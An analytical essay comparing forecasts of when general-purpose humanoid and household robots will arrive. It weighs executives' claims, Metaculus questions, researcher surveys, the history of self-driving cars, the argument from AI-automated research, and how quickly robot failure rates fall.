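Several of the dates below come from Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026), which summarises statements by Musk, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Jonathan Hurst of Agility. Gajewski's comes from a briefing by The Economist that Hindustan Times republished in November. Brooks (2026) gives his own forecast and quotes an unnamed chief executive in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave his forecast in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

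| Speaker | What the speaker sells | Forecast | Kind of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Tesla's humanoid, Optimus | Sales to the public possible by the end of 2027, for as little as $20,000 | Product |
| Huang | Chips and software for robots | Humanoids match human ability in 2026 | Demonstration |
| Gajewski | Pantograph's robotics research | A robot that can assemble its own siblings, in under two years | Demonstration |
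| Levine | Robot foundation models | Robots run a household by themselves, with 2030 as the median | Demonstration or product |
| Head of a humanoid company | Humanoids | Robots in 10% of American households by 2030 | Share of homes |
| Hurst | Warehouse humanoids | Useful work in homes in about ten years | Product |
| Brooks | Wheeled warehouse robots | Deployed robots' dexterity stays "pathetic" next to human hands beyond 2036 | Product |

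Wang Xingxing, who founded the humanoid maker Unitree, has spoken of two to ten years. That range covers nearly every date in the table.

Musk's record is a reason to treat his date with caution. In July 2024 he wrote that Tesla would have genuinely useful humanoids working in its own factories in 2025, and that he hoped it would produce them in large numbers for other companies in 2026. In January 2026, according to Newsroom America, he said that only some Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in Tesla's factories. Forecasters on Metaculus (2024) expected slower progress. In October 2025, their median date for Optimus going on sale to American consumers was May 2029, and they gave Tesla an 18% chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2027.

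There is little time left for Huang's claim to come true. Humanoids can now outrun people, but in November The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* observed that robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet. Its subtitle nevertheless says workable humanoids "do not look far off". In AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin says that the case for humanoids as drop-in replacements for workers assumes functioning humanoid robots, which he says absolutely do not exist today.

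Gajewski's forecast is bolder than it sounds because robots have far smaller screws and cables than IKEA furniture, and when Epoch AI rated robots in February, none had done more than fragments of assembling that furniture. The forecast is also more modest than it sounds, because a robot that assembles others like itself from finished motors, batteries and computer chips would still depend on all the factories that make those parts.

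The claim about American households is the easiest to test with arithmetic. The United States has about 130 million households, so 10% is 13 million robots. If companies place 10,000 robots in homes in 2026, the number they place each year would have to grow almost sixfold annually to reach that total by 2030. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks calls very high for any complex technology. Humanoid shipments almost quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, but from a very small number, and most of the robots went to shows and laboratories.

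Morgan Stanley's forecast of nearly a billion humanoids by 2050, reported by Newsroom America, is less extreme than it looks. Companies shipped about 15,000 in 2025 and will probably ship about 50,000 in 2026. To reach a billion by 2050, the world's stock would then have to double about every 21 months for 24 years.

Hurst and Brooks have commercial interests too, and both would lose little if household humanoids took longer. Agility sells robots to warehouses, and Brooks co-founded Robust AI, whose wheeled robots carry goods in warehouses and factories. Brooks also words many of his forecasts as "no earlier than", so slow progress cannot prove them wrong, and he scores them himself. His forecast about dexterity has a deadline but no way to measure it, and he concedes that robots' dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. The forecast would be more useful if he specified, for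 example, how many times slower than a person a robot may be.

### Dates from people with no robot to sell

The most optimistic of the independent forecasts comes from Metaculus, where 112 forecasters in July 2026 gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn from video will go on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. The figure had been about 45% in October 2025. The forecasters' reasons include falling Chinese prices and Physical Intelligence's announcement of π0.7.

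Price is no longer the main obstacle, since many humanoids already cost less than $20,000. Unitree's average price fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times. The outcome will therefore depend largely on what counts as "general-purpose" and on how well the robot has to learn. A robot that learns to wipe a table from a video, but does it correctly only half the time, might meet the forecast's criteria and still be too unreliable for its owner.

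Forecast dates are later when the robot must also be reliable. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus (2024) gave August 2032 as the median date for a "reliable and general household robot". They gave it a one-in-four chance of arriving before late April 2029 and the same chance of arriving after June 2038, which implies a chance of roughly 30% before 2030. *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a similar question on a play-money market, stood at 49% for the same deadline in December 2025. It requires only that someone develop such a robot, so a convincing demonstration may be enough.

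The forecast for a robot that can change a diaper was much later, July 2041. People might consider a robot general-purpose long before they would trust it with a baby.

Sales forecasts are bolder than capability forecasts. In October 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was that 3.47 million humanoids would be sold for household tasks before 2031. If companies sell 10,000 in 2026, sales would have to quadruple every year to reach that total. Only 23 people contributed, so a few optimists could have raised the median considerably.

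Larger panels mostly forecast something other than general-purpose robots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expects this in 2050 if it happens at all. The median superforecaster says 2047. But the definition only requires a system to beat a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, so a system could meet it without being able to pick up an object.

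The widest survey includes physical work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports on 2,778 researchers who answered in 2023, about 15% of those AI Impacts reached. Together they gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every possible task by 2047. They gave a 10% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2037, but their estimate did not reach 50% until 2116.

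These two answers are inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better than people in 2047, it is hard to see why any occupation would take another 69 years to automate. Between the 2022 survey and this one, a year later, the date for tasks also moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. The answers are therefore better evidence of researchers' uncertainty than of when robots will arrive.

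### What researchers expected in 2016

An older version of the same survey is more useful, because some of its dates have passed. Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 when AI would be able to do particular tasks, and published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year of deciding to try. Three of the tasks required a robot:

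| Task | Median date | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Good quality on towels and some clothes by 2026, but slower than people |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with general robot hardware | Late 2024 | Still ahead in October 2025, judging by Metaculus |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets, on two legs | Spring 2028 | A robot ran 100 metres faster than any person in 2026 |

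Robots clearly missed the forecast date for laundry. Almost five years later, even DYNA's towel-folding robots are slower than people, by Epoch AI's estimate. Nobody has shown that a leading laboratory would reach human speed within a year if it tried, though a generous judge could say so.

Folding laundry is also less informative about general-purpose robots than the researchers of 2016 might have assumed. Benjie Holson, who devised the Humanoid Olympics, wrote in IEEE Spectrum that basic folding suits today's techniques especially well. He warned that success at folding does not mean the same techniques can do any task, and that truly general-purpose robots will require new ones.

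The LEGO forecast has fared no better. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus still didn't expect a machine to build with LEGO as well as a kindergartner can until March 2027.

The date forecast in 2016 for running, by contrast, may turn out to be too cautious. Understanding AI reports that a robot covered 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, while the fastest one a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. However, a sprint on a track is easier than running five kilometres through a city.

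The same researchers were far too cautious about mathematics. They expected AI to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for undergraduates, in about 2050. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had outscored the best human entrant on the 2024 exam. AI managed abstract reasoning much earlier than the researchers expected and handling objects later than they expected, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

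Doubters have also misjudged robots' progress in handling objects. Holson presented each of his 15 events as something that would push the state of the art. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months, which he called "wild". The robot failed about half the time and took four to ten times as long as a person at almost all of them, and its developers used 176 examples to teach it to turn a sock inside out. Even so, anyone forecasting only the first demonstrations would probably have expected them later.

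### The self-driving record

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of robots leaving prepared surroundings, and people with detailed knowledge of them made the early forecasts. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran the Google self-driving project that later became Waymo, said that his eleven-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". In 2016 Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. The same year, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, and that owning a car would be as outdated as the DVD by 2025.

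None of these forecasts came true on time. Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota in 2021, and Argo AI, which was to supply Ford's self-driving technology, shut down in 2022. As of September 2026, Waymo carried passengers in 11 cities, according to Understanding AI, but nobody could buy a fully self-driving car.

The forecasts were wrong by very different amounts, depending on the event they predicted. In October 2015, a Google car drove a blind man, alone, on public streets in Austin. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. A 2015 forecast of a small driverless service within five years would have been right, but Zimmer's forecast about the share of rides is still far from true.

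Brooks did much better with cautious dates. In January 2018 he wrote that driverless taxis would reach one major American city no earlier than 2021, ten cities no earlier than 2025, and fifty of the hundred largest no earlier than 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026. In the summer of 2026 Brooks declared his third date safe, because Waymo would have to increase the number of cities it serves fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He may have been too cautious elsewhere. Waymo passengers can already choose most addresses in the service area, which is close to a milestone he dated no earlier than 2032.

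If Physical Intelligence's 2025 trial in three strangers' homes corresponded to the Austin ride and home robots followed the same schedule, a small public service would open in 2030 and reach about a dozen cities in 2036. Levine's forecast of 2030 would then be right about the opening, and Hurst's forecast of ten years would be right about the expansion.

### How far the comparison goes

In a recent essay quoted by Understanding AI, roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins write that learning for robot manipulation now "feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars". Both fields quickly produced good demonstrations and then ran into a long list of rare cases, which companies use people to handle.

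Human backup can fail when many machines need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights. Waymo had programmed them to ask a person for confirmation in some of these cases, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer, and waiting cars blocked traffic. A company with 100,000 household robots would face the same problem if they all needed help with a new type of dishwasher on the same evening. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

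The most important difference between driving and manipulation is how much harm a mistake does. Road crashes in the United States kill about one person per 80 million miles driven, or one per roughly 2.7 million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. A driverless car has to match that rate just to be as safe as an ordinary driver. A robot that drops a sock every hour can pick it up again. Levine argues that this makes manipulation easier to learn than driving, because a robot can make a mistake in a customer's home, correct it and learn from the correction.

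A robot can also take longer than a self-driving car to interpret what it sees. A laundry robot can pause for ten seconds over a sleeve without causing harm, but a car that paused that long at a junction would cause a traffic jam.

These advantages are smaller in parts of a home. Mistakes around knives, hot oil or small children can cause serious injuries, and a legged robot falls over if its motors stop. Brooks estimates that the danger from a falling robot grows roughly with the cube of its weight. If so, a falling 70-kilogram robot is about eight times as dangerous as a 35-kilogram one. Makers can build light robots, but these are too weak to help an elderly person out of bed, which is one of the main reasons companies give for building humanoids.

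The home is harder than the road in two other respects. A household robot has hundreds of jobs to do, without the markings, signs and legal code that guide a self-driving taxi in its one job. A taxi's fares can also pay for expensive sensors and support staff, while a household robot has to fit a family's budget. The fact that mistakes do less harm at home is therefore a good reason to expect limited home robots sooner than the history of self-driving cars suggests, but a weak reason to expect a robot that does everything.

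### The argument from automated research

The strongest case for early dates says that past rates of progress are the wrong guide, because AI will soon do the research itself. It has four steps:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, which makes progress much faster.
2. A robot's policy is software, so it improves too. Better algorithms get more skill out of the same recordings, and better world models replace some of the recordings.
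3. Existing robot bodies are good enough for many jobs, as teleoperation shows, so better software makes them useful at once.
4. Useful robots earn money, which pays for more factories, and eventually robots do much of the work of building robots.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought develop the last step in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In their account, AI first directs human workers and raises physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robots and factories together could copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, superintelligent systems similarly organise the rapid conversion of existing factories to make robots. Car makers produce some 90 million vehicles a year, each far heavier than a humanoid, so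 converting their factories could raise robot output above today's level.

Even if the stock of humanoids doubled every year from its present level, it would take 14 years to reach a billion. Davidson and Hadshar's doubling also begins only after AI can do essentially all cognitive work. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right about when that will happen, the doubling has only about a one-in-five chance of beginning before 2039.

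The main reply is that data collection, testing and construction run at physical speed. A simple formula shows what this implies. Suppose a development programme takes *T* years, a share *f* of that time goes into thinking and coding, and AI makes this part *s* times as fast. The programme then takes

$$T_{\text{new}}=T\left[(1-f)+\frac{f}{s}\right]$$

If thinking takes up half of a ten-year programme and AI makes that half ten times faster, the programme takes 5.5 years. Even if the thinking took no time, the programme would still take five years. If thinking takes up 80%, a tenfold speed-up cuts the programme to 2.8 years. So the two sides disagree mainly about *f*, the share of the programme spent on thinking, which nobody has measured for robotics.

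Some physical work can run in parallel, so a thousand robots can complete 30,000 hours of safety testing in 30 hours. NVIDIA's coding agents already run experiments on several robots at once. Wear is harder to speed up. A machine that bends one of Reflex's wires once a second takes 231 days to reach the company's target of 20 million bends. Agility found the fault in Digit's legs only after robots had been working for a while, and more thinking would not have made the circuit board bend sooner.

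Brooks makes a broader version of this reply. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach really solid laboratory demonstrations. He has also written that he has rarely seen a technology go from such a demonstration into a deployed robot in under ten years. DYNA's towel robots are an exception, though a narrow one, because they reached paying customers within three years of RT-2. His timescales describe research by people, so they can't by themselves refute a forecast that people will no longer do most of the research.

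Specialists also disagree about the first steps of the argument. METR (2025), a group that measures AI systems' abilities, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on how faster AI research would affect society. Some participants expected it to transform the economy and others doubted it, but the survey included only eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, too few to settle much. Forecasters seem to underestimate software progress. In the spring of 2026, the institute's experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people about 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

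### What separates early dates from late ones

Once forecasters agree on which event they are predicting, their dates depend most on how quickly they expect the failure rate to fall. Figure's robots failed at 44% of their chores in September 2026. If a 1% failure rate is good enough for a household product, robots would reach it in mid-2029 with the rate halving every six months, in early 2032 with it halving every year, and in the second half of 2037 with it halving every two years. Changing the halving time alone produces almost the whole range of forecasts, from Levine's to Brooks's.

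The evidence on how quickly robots' failure rates halve is mixed. Generalist's average failure rate on three tasks fell from 36% to 1% in about five months, but the company chose the tasks and trained for each of them. Holson's second list of challenges went more than seven months without an announced solution. Results for the same set of chores, tested in new homes each time over several years, would narrow the range of forecasts more than another survey would, but nobody has published any yet.

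Forecasts with early dates also assume that skills carry over between tasks. If every new chore needs an hour of data, a company can add a thousand chores in a few months, but a customer whose chore isn't among them still has to wait. Understanding AI, which expects the remaining problems to take "many years — maybe even decades", gives an example from Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then handed a backpack with buckles. It is unclear whether today's robots could manage the buckles.

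Levine also expects limited robots to improve by collecting data at work, much as Goldberg proposes. This requires customers who will accept a robot that needs help, and helpers cheap enough to make the business viable. In its briefing, The Economist expects robots to begin with low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps in the home, where a slow robot does little harm. Brooks thinks most humanoid companies will quietly close and the survivors will turn to specialised machines with wheels, simpler grippers or extra arms, which people will still call humanoids.
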